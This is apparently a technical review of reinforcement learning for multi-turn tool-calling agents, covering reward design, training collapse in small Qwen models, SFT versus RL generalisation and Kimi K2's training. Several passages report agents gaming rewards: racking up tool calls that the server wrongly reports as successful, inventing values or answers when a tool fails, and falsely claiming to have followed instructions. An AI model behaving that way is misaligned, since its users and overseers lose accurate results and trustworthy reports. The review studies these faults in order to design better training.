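The check also depends on an answer key, and some of the original keys were wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for a cleaned version of the airline tasks, keeps only 26 of the original 50. Some of the discarded tasks had keys that required cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations, and the annotators found customer errors in 47, including 13 where the error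 made the task impossible. If customers made tasks impossible as often in training, about 43% of groups of four attempts would contain at least one that the agent couldn't complete.

### Turn rewards that backfired

Even a perfect check of the outcome gives the same credit to every turn of a 40-turn conversation. Process rewards, which score each turn, are supposed to fix this. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tried both outcome and process rewards on the airline tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models made four attempts at each task, with another language model playing the customer.

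The first set of turn rewards was based on common sense. A tool call that exactly matched one in the task's reference solution received 1.0, and a partial match received at least 0.5. A lookup received 0.3, since an agent needs information before it can act, and any other change to the database received 0.1. Failed calls received −0.1 and repeated calls −0.2.

These rewards entered training through MT-GRPO, a version of GRPO that also compares attempts turn by turn. In a conversation of $K$ turns, the advantage of turn $k$ in attempt $i$ is

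$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A_{i,l}^{I}$$

where $A_i^{O}$ compares the final results of the attempts, as ordinary GRPO does, and $A_{i,l}^{I}$ compares the rewards they earned at turn $l$. Each turn gets credit for itself and for the turns that follow it.

The 30-billion-parameter model had these scores on the 50 airline tasks of tau2-bench, with four tries at each:

| Training | Steps | Success rate | Tasks solved in all four tries |
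|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% | – |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 480 | 54.0% | 30% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward | 60 | 68.0% | 44% |
| MT-GRPO, first turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% | 28% |
| First turn rewards, new advantage formula | 251 | 56.5% | 32% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | – | 69.5% | 53% |

With the first turn rewards, the model scored 14 points lower than with the outcome reward alone, and 4 points lower than before any training. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

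### Advantages that point the wrong way

Modecrua and colleagues noticed that the turn rewards and the outcome often pushed training in opposite directions. Suppose two of four attempts succeed. With the $G-1$ version of the standard deviation, each success has an outcome advantage of +0.87 and each failure has −0.87. At the third turn, three attempts look up a reservation and receive a reward of 0.3, while the fourth only sends the customer a message and receives 0. Comparing the four rewards gives each lookup a turn advantage of +0.50.

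In a failed attempt, the lookup's total is then $0.50 - 0.87 = -0.37$, ignoring later turns. The developers wanted to encourage lookups, but this update makes them less likely. In the actual training data, the turn reward alone gave lookups an average advantage of +0.05, and adding the outcome reward lowered it to −0.65.

This is probably not the main reason for the low score. Ordinary GRPO also penalises useful lookups in failed attempts, and depends on successful attempts to offset this. In the example, a lookup in a successful attempt gets +1.37, so training across the whole group still favours lookups, whichever attempt skipped one. Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5% of the 14-point gap to misdirected advantages, 25% to updates on turns that had little to do with the result, and 70% to a lower learning rate (the size of each update) in the run with turn rewards.

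A low learning rate does not easily explain a score below the starting point, because smaller updates should leave a model closer to where it began. The length of training is another possible cause. The run with turn rewards lasted three times as long as the successful run with an outcome reward, and when the smaller model trained on outcomes alone, its score dropped significantly after step 70. The table also shows a second 14-point gap, between GRPO and MT-GRPO with an outcome reward. Without turn rewards, the sum in the formula is zero and the two methods are mathematically the same, so that gap presumably comes from the length of training or other settings. The turn rewards may well have lowered the score, but 14 points is a poor estimate of how much.

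### Setting the rewards from data

The team's remedy, iterative reward calibration, replaces intuition about what a turn is worth with a measurement:

1. Collect attempts from the current model and sort every turn into a category, such as exact match, lookup or failed call.
2. Measure how strongly the presence of each category correlates with success.
3. Set the category's reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is negligible.
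4. Compute the resulting advantages, check that each category's average has the intended sign, and repeat if any does not.

Two or three rounds of adjusting the rewards were enough. In 5,952 attempts, lookups were about equally common in successes and failures (50.1% and 50.0%), so their reward was cut from 0.3 to 0. Database changes that weren't in the reference solution were slightly more common in failures, so their reward was cut from 0.1 to −0.1. Exact matches with the reference solution kept their reward of 1.0 because they appeared in 68.4% of successes and only 1.3% of failures.

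An agent can hardly cancel the right booking without finding it first, so lookups are useful even though their correlation with success is zero. This model already looked things up in both successful and failed attempts, so rewarding it for lookups taught it nothing. If a later version began to skip lookups, their presence would start to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, which is a good reason to repeat the measurement.

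Modecrua and colleagues also changed how the rewards become advantages:

$$g_{i,k} = r_{i,k} + \gamma\, g_{i,k+1}, \qquad A_{i,k} = \operatorname{GN}(g_{i,k}) + \lambda A_i^{O}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the reward for turn $k$, and $g_{i,k}$ adds the discounted rewards that follow it. The last reward is the outcome, so $g_{i,K}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GN stands for the usual comparison within the group. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an outcome 20 turns away adds only 12% of its value to $g_{i,k}$, and $\lambda = 0.3$ shrinks the separate outcome term to less than a third of its size. On its own, the new formula recovered only 2.5 of the 14 points.

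With calibrated rewards, the larger model rose from 58.0% to 69.5% and the smaller one from 63.8% to 66.7%. The outcome reward alone had already brought the larger model to 68.0%, so calibration added only 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test conversations. The rise from 44% to 53% in tasks solved on all four tries is more interesting, since an airline would care about consistency. The smaller model's gain is about six conversations, and its scores in different runs with calibrated rewards ranged from 59.1% to 68.0%, so the gain could easily be noise.

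In the task with the flattering customer, the untrained model took 56 turns and tried to cancel the wrong reservation, while the trained model took 28 and made both reference calls correctly. This is only one example of the improvement that a higher score can represent.

At least some of the test tasks may be corrected versions of tasks the models trained on. The models were trained on the original tau-bench and tested on tau2-bench, and Modecrua and colleagues say that the two sets of tasks don't overlap. But both versions have 50 airline tasks, and Barres and colleagues call the airline tasks in tau2-bench "verified" while presenting only the telecom tasks as new. *MUA-RL* (2025) had also already described an agent trained with simulated users and tested on tau-bench, so the team was mistaken in believing that its results were the first published for RL on this benchmark.

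### A checklist in place of the final check

Both the outcome reward and the turn rewards need a reference solution. Many conversations don't have one, for example when the agent should ask a clarifying question or suggest an alternative. *CM2* covers such cases with a checklist for each customer message. Its training environment simulates more than 5,000 tools. If the agent makes the same call as in a recorded conversation, it gets the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model generates a result.

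GPT-5 wrote the checklists from recorded conversations, for about $0.10 per conversation. In one conversation, the payments for a van exceed the customer's $500 target. To pass one item on the checklist, the agent must offer a cheaper option, such as a smaller vehicle or a longer loan term, instead of going on to write a caption with hashtags. The item has a definition of passing, examples of failure and a weight of 0.2, and it counts only after another item has passed. It is also compulsory, so the conversation ends early if the agent fails it, because the customer's next message comes from the recording and would no longer make sense.

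A judging model answers each question with yes or no. The reward for a whole conversation is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, s_{t,c}$$

where $L$ is the number of customer messages, $s_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent satisfied item $c$ after message $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_{t,c}$ for each message add up to 1. If an agent satisfies items worth 0.8 after the first message and 0.6 after the second, it earns 0.7. GRPO then compares this number with the rewards of other attempts. The team prefers yes-or-no questions to a mark out of ten because a judge answers them more consistently, and GRPO can magnify small random differences between marks.

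Because the judge checks the list after every step, the team could reward the conversation as a whole or credit the particular message or step that satisfied an item. It compared all three. The model learned fastest at first with step-level credit, but training then collapsed earliest and most severely. With a single reward for the whole conversation, the model kept improving. *CM2* attributes the difference to noise: a wrong verdict from the judge or an inconsistent reply from the simulated tools directly distorts the credit for one step, whereas errors partly cancel in an average over the conversation. The team therefore chose many detailed criteria and one reward per conversation, which it calls "Sparse in assignment; Dense in criteria".

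It trained an 8-billion-parameter base model, first by SFT on 8,000 conversations and then by RL on 8,000 harder ones. For comparison, it also ran a second round of SFT on those harder conversations instead of RL. Scores are percentages, except for ToolSandbox, which gives partial credit on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Further SFT | RL with checklists | Existing 8B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
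| tau2-bench, average | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 23.5 | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 19.5 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 12.1 | 16.9 | 22.4 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 26.8 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |

The gains over SFT are about 8 points on tau2-bench, 10 on BFCL-V4 and 12 on ToolSandbox. Most of the tau2-bench gain came from retail, while airline rose by only 3.5 points. The training conversations had at most 30 turns and 10,000 tokens, but tau2-bench can require 200 turns and more than 30,000 tokens. This may be why an existing model of the same size still did better on tau2-bench. When the team trained that existing model with 5,000 conversations that used the benchmark's own airline and retail tools, its average rose to 41.4%, compared with 32.8% after SFT on the same data. Its telecom score rose from 22.4% to 37.0%, although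 the new data didn't cover telecom.

These results show that a checklist can be used to train an agent where no final check exists. The judge was a fairly small model, with 3 billion active parameters, and the trained agent outscored it on BFCL-V4 and ToolSandbox. But *CM2* does not compare checklists with an outcome reward on the same tasks, so its results give no reason to switch to checklists where a reliable check is available. A checklist written from one recorded conversation may also penalise an agent that solves the problem another way.

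### Paying an agent to call tools

An airline agent can change a booking only by calling a tool, but an agent that operates a computer can often do a task in two ways. To turn a heading red, for example, it can click through the menus, guided by screenshots, or call a tool that does it in one step. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, gave two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both options on 309 desktop tasks. When tools were added, the score of the version that reasons before acting rose from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the other version's fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. Even the reasoning version called a tool in fewer than a quarter of the tasks where one could help.

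The team first trained the model with a reward for the outcome, plus small penalties for long attempts. Scores on the training tasks rose, but no combination of settings improved the score on other tasks. This reward also could not teach the model to use the harder tools, because the model never made a successful call to them.

The next experiment added a bonus for tool calls. The advantage of step $t$ in an attempt of $T$ steps became

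$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma} + 0.1\, b_t$$

where $R$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its group, and $b_t$ is 1 for a tool call that runs without an error and 0 otherwise. To prevent easy gains, lookups and repeated calls earned nothing. The team added the bonus after the group comparison because inside $R$ it would have shrunk to almost nothing.

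The bonus raised tool use on spreadsheet tasks from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but the model didn't solve any more of the 48 held-out tasks. Almost all its calls ran without an error, yet none of 23 attempts to find and replace text or 16 attempts to convert a file did what the task required. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing, and the bonus rewarded calls that the server reported as successful.

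Here the bonus of 0.10 for a tool call outweighed the outcome, which contributed only about 0.07 per step. A tool call in a failed attempt would still get roughly $-0.07 + 0.10 = +0.03$, so training encouraged tool calls whether or not they helped. The airline experiment had the opposite problem, because the outcome outweighed the turn reward for lookups. Any developer who combines the two kinds of reward has to choose their relative size, and can easily make either one too large.

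Fan and colleagues conclude that the problem is the data rather than the reward design, and propose training on examples of stronger models using tools correctly. They are probably right about the hardest tools. A bonus for calls that change the document would be a better reward, but it would have had nothing to reinforce in those 39 failed calls. Instructions in the prompt also made the model call tools more often without improving its results, which suggests that the problem was how well it used them rather than how often.

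### When finer rewards are worth the cost

An outcome reward is the sensible place to start if a model already succeeds in some attempts and a program can check the result. It gave the larger airline model 10 of the 11.5 points it gained. Turn rewards added the rest, but they required a list of correct calls for every task and an analysis of nearly 6,000 attempts. Errors in the answer key can also affect turn rewards, because the list of correct calls is part of that key. Other ways of giving finer credit require extra work too. Kang and colleagues mention training critics, labeling individual steps, and running extra attempts from the middle of a trajectory.

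The case for finer rewards is stronger when nearly every attempt fails. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains agents that talk to customers by voice, adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed attempts that would all have scored 0 might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, giving GRPO different scores to compare. This gets training started, but it favours the attempt with the most working calls, and the computer-use experiment shows that a high number of working calls can mean little. Such a bonus makes most sense as a temporary aid, for tasks where working calls usually bring the agent closer to the goal.

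Finer rewards can also correct faults that the final result doesn't reveal. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B often identified missing information, such as a phone number, and then called the tool with an invented value. Training with an outcome reward raised the model's score on multi-turn BFCL tasks from 45.5% to 53.0%. But in a test where no tool was available, the trained model hallucinated one in 62.2% of cases, up from 59.8% before training.

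They then added a score for every token the model wrote. A frozen copy of the original model estimates how probable the token is in the actual situation, where for example the customer hasn't given a phone number, and in a paired situation where the customer has. Tokens that are more probable in the actual situation get a positive score, which rewards the model for asking for the number instead of inventing one. With this addition, the BFCL score was 55.2% and the hallucination rate was 56.1%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the added score barely changed the BFCL score (54.3% to 54.8%) but cut the hallucination rate from 56.9% to 45.0%.

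Medical interviews pose a similar problem, since a correct diagnosis doesn't show which questions were needed to reach it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) rewards each question for the information it gains, and reports a case in which this works better than an outcome reward. It calculates that gain with a formula instead of having a model judge the agent's reasoning. This avoids a danger that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, in which a model rewarded for plausible steps learns to sound right while becoming less reliable.

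Developers can combine different kinds of reward within a conversation. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method in which a program grades the actions it can check and a judging model grades the rest. The combination outperformed either kind of grading alone. For an airline agent, a program would check cancellations against the database and a judging model would decide whether the agent explained a refusal properly. The finer rewards, however, should be used only in training. The clinical study leaves them out of its evaluation because a model can get better at earning them without getting better at the task.

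## Two small Qwen models: reinforcement learning that collapses without demonstrations

The airline models that Modecrua and colleagues trained could already complete about 60% of their tasks, so most groups of attempts contained both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. A model that can barely use tools is a harder test of the outcome reward. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, the small open models Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. With RL alone, both lost most or all of what little multi-step tool-use ability they had.

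The questions came from the multi-turn part of BFCL V3, where one mistake fails the whole conversation. Its four settings are ordinary conversations, conversations with a missing tool, conversations with a missing detail, and conversations with very long contexts. The team trained on 100 questions from each of the first three settings and kept the rest for testing. It left the long-context questions out of training because of their length.

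The reward was 1 if the final state of the simulated systems and the sequence of calls both matched the reference solution, and 0 otherwise. Each model trained for 300 steps, making a group of eight attempts at each question. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 3.5% of the test questions and Qwen3-1.7B solved 12.5%. At those rates, all eight attempts would fail in about three-quarters of groups for the weaker model and a third for the stronger one, and such groups give GRPO no training signal.

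### How the tool calls fell apart

A model marks the structure of its output with special control tokens. One opens a tool call, one closes it, and one ends the model's turn. The harness needs these markers to tell a call from ordinary text. Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states according to how well the markers held up:

- A healthy tool call has matching opening and closing markers with a valid tool name and arguments between them.
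- A healthy response is ordinary text that ends properly and contains no tool markers.
- Polluted text has stray or incomplete markers in it, such as an answer that begins "The result is" and continues with an empty tool call.
- A collapsed output consists of markers and nothing else.

Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced mostly healthy tool calls and ordinary answers. Then pieces of tool-call markup began to appear in the answers. The control tokens became more and more probable, until the model mostly wrote an opening marker followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. The reward dropped suddenly, and the model's output probabilities moved far from the original model's. Qwen3-1.7B was less unstable, but it still finished with a score of 1.5%.

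Hao and colleagues blame the lack of any training signal that protects the structure of a call. That doesn't fully explain why the model starts making empty calls, because an empty call earns 0 like any other failure, so the reward doesn't favor it. The model's failure to recover is easier to explain. Once all eight attempts are empty, every advantage is zero, and the only remaining training signal is a penalty for drifting from the original model, which had a weight of just 0.0001.

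Other researchers have proposed different causes of collapse. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) summarises several for search agents. One is that successful and failed attempts often contain nearly the same tool calls, so an update that discourages the failures can also suppress correct behaviour. Another is that the outputs degenerate into a fixed template that ignores the question. *ARLArena* (2026) traces collapse to loose clipping and reports steady improvement with clipping on the probability ratio of a whole sequence. More than one of these explanations could be true, and nobody seems to have tested them against each other on these two models.

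### What survived

The team argues that the collapsed model could still use tools and that the broken format merely hid this ability. Its evidence comes from ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, with unfamiliar tools and its own template for writing calls. After RL, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0 on ACEBench when it had to write calls in the usual Qwen format, down from 31.6 before RL. With the ACEBench template, it scored 24.8, close to its 26.0 before RL.

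That is convincing evidence that the model could still choose a tool and fill in its arguments. It is very little evidence about chains of calls, because even the untrained model scored 2.5 in the Qwen format and 0 in the other on the multi-turn part of ACEBench. There is also no sign that RL had taught the model something the broken format hid, since the score with the new template was slightly below the starting score.

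### Five ways to add supervision

The usual remedy is to run SFT before RL. The team tried this with reference solutions from BFCL and, separately, with ToolACE, an existing collection of tool-use examples. The SFT stage split each conversation into single steps, while RL required the model to complete the whole conversation.

The next remedy replaces one of the model's eight attempts with an expert trajectory, the reference solution, so the group contains a success to learn from even if the other seven attempts fail. But the model would hardly ever have written that solution itself, and raising the probability of its unlikely tokens changed the model's behaviour quickly. The team treated the expert's tokens as if the model had produced them. It left out a correction used in LUFFY, the method that inspired this remedy, so the poor result shouldn't count against LUFFY.

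In two of the eight attempts, the prompt includes a hint about how to solve the task. The training system deletes the hint before it updates the model, so that the model learns to do the task without it. The drawback is that the update then uses probabilities for a different prompt from the one the model answered.

The two remaining remedies alternate between RL and SFT. After a round of RL, SFT trains the model on reference solutions to the questions it failed on every attempt. This supplies demonstrations for the questions that give GRPO no signal. The RL rounds get longer, from 50 steps to 100 and then 150 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

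The last remedy adds written reflections to this. GPT-5-mini reads an attempt alongside the correct calls, explains what went wrong, and describes similar situations with the right calls for each. In one example, a user asked the agent to post to a social media account but gave no login details, so the agent guessed the username "user" and the password "pass". GPT-5-mini writes that the agent should have asked for them. SFT then trains the small model to write such reflections itself.

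These are the average scores after the last training step, on a scale of 0 to 100. The team tested only Qwen2.5-1.5B on ACEBench:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, BFCL | Qwen3-1.7B, BFCL | ACEBench, Qwen format | ACEBench, own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| RL alone | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT on BFCL | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT on BFCL, then RL | 17.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
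| SFT on ToolACE, then RL | 17.3 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Expert trajectory in the group | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| Hints | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| RL alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same with written reflections | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Alternating RL with SFT was the only use of RL that worked for both models, and the demonstrations probably account for most of the improvement. SFT alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by about 13 points, and alternating it with RL on the failed questions added only about three more. The reflections helped Qwen2.5-1.5B but hurt the other model. They also include material from GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, so the gain may come from extra examples rather than from learning to reflect.

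The zeros for Qwen3-1.7B after SFT may be largely due to a mismatch between its SFT examples and RL prompts. The model normally writes a reasoning section before it answers, and the prompt has to contain an empty one to switch this off. The RL prompts included the empty section, but the SFT examples did not. Hao and colleagues think this mismatch was the main cause of the collapse. The system also removed the empty section before each update, which creates the same problem as deleting a hint. *RTPO* (2026), which proposes a more stable training method, lists mismatched contexts among the main sources of instability in multi-turn RL.

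The table also shows only the final result of each run. Qwen3-1.7B did much better during RL with prior SFT than without it, until it collapsed. A developer would normally save checkpoints regularly and keep a good one from before the collapse. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether training stays stable for 300 steps than about the best result RL can reach.

### The cost in unfamiliar settings

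SFT made the model heavily dependent on one tool-call format. When tested in ACEBench's own format, the model's score fell from 26.0 to 0 after SFT. Alternating SFT with RL lowered it to 8.8, or to 12.0 with reflections. When the tools were new but the format was familiar, scores fell less, from 31.6 to between 21.6 and 25.8.

No method beat the untrained model in either ACEBench column. Training made Qwen2.5-1.5B better at BFCL and worse at using tools in general, which is not very surprising with only 300 training questions. If the listed RL batch size of 60 means 60 questions per step, the model went through each question about 60 times. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the amount of data affects the results.

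### Does RL generalise better than imitation?

This is largely consistent with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which found that models trained with RL coped with changed rules and unfamiliar images, while SFT tended to make them memorise the training data. It also found that SFT was still necessary before RL to stabilise the output format. In the Qwen experiment, SFT tied the model to a format, but RL without SFT made the model stop following it.

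A larger experiment gives a clearer comparison. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up places, phone numbers and ticket prices with 12 tools. One copy learned from demonstrations and another from GRPO, with 6,050 training examples available. Then the team changed the tools. The last four rows below are averages over three tools that it altered one at a time, and all scores are percentages:

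| Test | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tool results come as plain text | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| A random code replaces the tool's name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| The description forbids using a familiar tool for the task | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| The tool returns an error, but another would work | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| The tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |

The RL model scored higher than the SFT model on every test, but it was more robust only on some. It lost 5 points when the tool's name was made meaningless, while the SFT model lost 17, so the RL model apparently relied more on the tool's description. When a tool returned nothing, the RL model lost 29 points and the SFT model lost 27. Both models also did badly when the team reversed the required order of the tools. If a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, the RL model often noticed the failure but made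 up an answer anyway. Every training task had a solution, so the model had never been rewarded for declining to answer.

Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the demonstrations to include misleading feedback, renamed tools and fatal errors, along with the right reaction to each. When the new description ruled out the familiar ticket-price tool, ordinary SFT had lost half of its accuracy and RL had lost 30%. SFT with the altered demonstrations lost only 4%. The SFT model also correctly declined 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) comes to a similar view from work on models that process images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with RL. Clean demonstrations in which every call succeeds seem to be largely why imitation generalises badly.

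Gains from RL can transfer poorly when the whole environment changes. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments at a time. After training in ALFWorld, a simulated household, the 3-billion-parameter model's score there rose from 13% to 92%, but its scores in the other four environments rose by an average of only 5 points. Training the larger model in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut its score in WebShop, a simulated shop, from 29% to 10%.

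### Size is only part of the explanation

The 3-billion-parameter model also shows that RL can work without demonstrations. It started at 13% in ALFWorld, about where Qwen3-1.7B started on BFCL, and learned the task from a reward of 0 or 1. But ALFWorld's short text commands are easier to write than structured tool calls, so there is less for RL to break.

Seven-billion-parameter models can collapse too. In *Don’t Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 BFCL questions with plain RL, and training collapsed within 70 steps. The same model reached 91.4% with GRPO in the experiment by Lv and colleagues, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. Possible explanations are that the place-lookup tasks in that experiment were simpler, that there were many more of them, that the untrained model already solved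 29%, and that a fifth of the reward was for correct formatting.

Lu and colleagues fixed the collapse without demonstrations. They first rewarded only valid formatting and valid tool calls, then rewarded partial progress and made the error messages more helpful. For example, the original environment responds to a bad flight booking with "No available route", while theirs returns a message that the airport code is invalid, which suggests looking up the code first. They then introduced harder questions and, in the final stage, removed the helpful messages. Xue, Zheng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to reason with code over several turns without demonstrations, although a plain version of the same training was unstable. A weak model therefore needs some source of information about valid tool use, and demonstrations are just one convenient source.

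Demonstrations are still effective for somewhat larger models. In *EnvFactory* (2026), SFT raised Qwen3-4B from 33.5% to 44.3% on multi-turn BFCL questions, and RL then raised it to 48.5%. RL worked without an SFT stage in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, by Zhu, Jin, Hao and colleagues (2026). GRPO raised the share of BFCL questions solved at least once in eight tries from 26.4% to 30.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen3-8B. Their training used 16 attempts per task instead of eight, different data and a drift penalty ten times as strong, so the success isn't necessarily due to model size.

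Evidence from much larger models is thin. Kwaipilot's open coding model collapsed even though it had 35 billion parameters and SFT before RL, but it made too many tool calls rather than empty ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a rapid collapse when many training samples shared the same long opening, which the developers fixed by taking only one turn from each trajectory. However, that model predicts how an environment will respond rather than acting as an agent. Prime Intellect reported no such collapse for the larger INTELLECT-3, which also had SFT before RL.

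Instability therefore carries over to larger models, at least in some form. *T²PO* (2026) finds that even leading methods for multi-turn RL remain sensitive to their settings and random seeds. The breakdown of control tokens may be much rarer in large models, which are usually trained on many correctly formatted tool calls before RL starts. We can't tell from the small Qwen models whether a large model would need demonstrations, because developers seldom start RL on a large model without them.

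### What RL adds when training holds

If demonstrations supply the format and much of the basic skill, RL may help the model recover from bad code. Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after RL on programming tasks where the model submits code, sees the test results and revises it. Given the same history, the model after RL wrote a better next version than the model before RL in only 46.8% of cases. This rose to 67.3% when the experimenters had damaged the previous version of the code. Starting from damaged code, the model solved 38.5% of the tasks after RL, compared with 22.9% before.

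This is direct evidence that RL can train models to recover from errors, an ability that long chains of calls depend on. The damage was artificial, so the result may not apply equally to models' own mistakes. The result matches the scores on whole tasks, where RL helped most when the model had plenty of turns. With 6 turns on BFCL instead of the usual 24, Qwen3-8B solved 4.8% of the questions at least once before RL and 3.8% after it. Zhu and colleagues then trained another copy with a random turn limit for each task and told it how many turns it had left. That copy reached 10.5% with 6 turns and 47.2% with 24, slightly better than the 45.0% that ordinary RL reached with 24.

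## Kimi K2 to Kimi K3: from simulated tools to 51 million sandboxes

Before RL, large models imitate examples of correctly formatted tool calls. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi-Researcher, explained how it produced these examples for Kimi K2, a general-purpose model from July 2025. It later described the training of two successors, K2.5 and K3. Within a year, it went from simulating most tools to running RL in millions of virtual machines.

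### Examples of tool use without real tools

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. As *Kimi K2* (2025) points out, ordinary text contains few examples of an agent planning and calling tools, and real services are costly to set up for practice. Moonshot therefore generated its examples:

1. The team took more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub, all written for MCP, and generated over 20,000 more. It started from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control, divided each into specific applications, and created tools for each application.
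2. It created thousands of agents by combining different system prompts (standing instructions) with different selections of tools.
3. It gave each agent tasks, from simple to complex. Every task had a rubric listing what counts as success, how the agent should use its tools, and points to check along the way.
4. A language model played a user with a particular personality and way of talking, the agent worked on the task, and a simulator answered the agent's tool calls.
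5. A judging model compared each trajectory with the rubric, and the team kept only the successful ones.

The simulator updated a stored state after each call, so later replies could reflect earlier actions. It also returned some partial failures on purpose. For example, a home-automation agent might try to switch off six lamps and be told that one didn't respond. Lv and colleagues found that models trained only on clean demonstrations handle tool failures badly, so these partial failures were probably useful.

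The surviving trajectories went into SFT. Moonshot compares the process to rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and throwing away the bad ones. A simulator's mistakes do less harm here than in GRPO. If a wrong reply from the simulator ruins a sensible attempt, the judge discards the attempt, which wastes only computing time. Bad attempts that the judge accepts are the greater danger, because SFT trains the model to imitate everything in them.

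For programming, Moonshot also used real sandboxes alongside the simulator, which ran the agent's code and the project's tests. The sandboxes ran on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, and more than 10,000 could run at once.

### Scores from tests and scores from the model itself

After SFT, Moonshot trained K2 with RL on some tasks that a program could check and some that a program couldn't. The checkable tasks included mathematics, logic puzzles and software issues from GitHub. For the mathematics, science and logic problems, the team measured how often the model already solved them and kept those of medium difficulty.

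Some of the other checks needed a judging model. One judge checked for factual claims that the context didn't support. This matters for agents because they can make up an answer when a search fails. Another check caught cases where the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

For creative writing and open questions, K2 graded itself. It wrote several responses and, acting as the critic, compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics described the general qualities Moonshot wanted, some targeted known ways of gaming the grader, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. A model that grades itself may reinforce its own preferences. To prevent this, Moonshot kept training the critic during RL on tasks with checkable answers. This assumes that getting better at judging mathematics or code also makes a model better at judging essays, which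 is plausible but hard to verify.

K2's RL algorithm resembles GRPO in comparing several attempts at the same task. For $K$ attempts with rewards $r_i$ and average reward $\bar r$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the whole attempt, the fraction compares its probability under the updated model and the previous one, and $\beta$ controls how far the model moves. Each bracket is zero when the logarithm equals $(r_i - \bar r)/\beta$. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and $\beta = 1$. The formula then aims to make each success about 2.12 times as probable and each failure 0.78 times as probable. With $\beta = 5$, the targets are only 1.16 and 0.95. If all eight attempts fail, the target is 1 for every attempt, so the formula holds the model where it is.

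Moonshot also added a separate loss on hand-picked examples during RL, to keep the model from forgetting them and from fitting the RL tasks too closely. This resembles the alternation between RL and SFT that worked for the small Qwen models.

Most of K2's published results compare it with other companies' models, which differ in every stage of training. One set of scores is more informative because *Kimi K2* lists the same models working in two ways. In the fixed workflow, which resembles Kimi-Dev's, the model writes a single patch without running tests. As an agent, it has a command line and an editor. The scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified:

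| Model | Fixed workflow | As an agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | +14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6 | 38.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4 | 34.4 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 54.6 | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2 | 72.7 | +22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0 | 72.5 | +19.5 |

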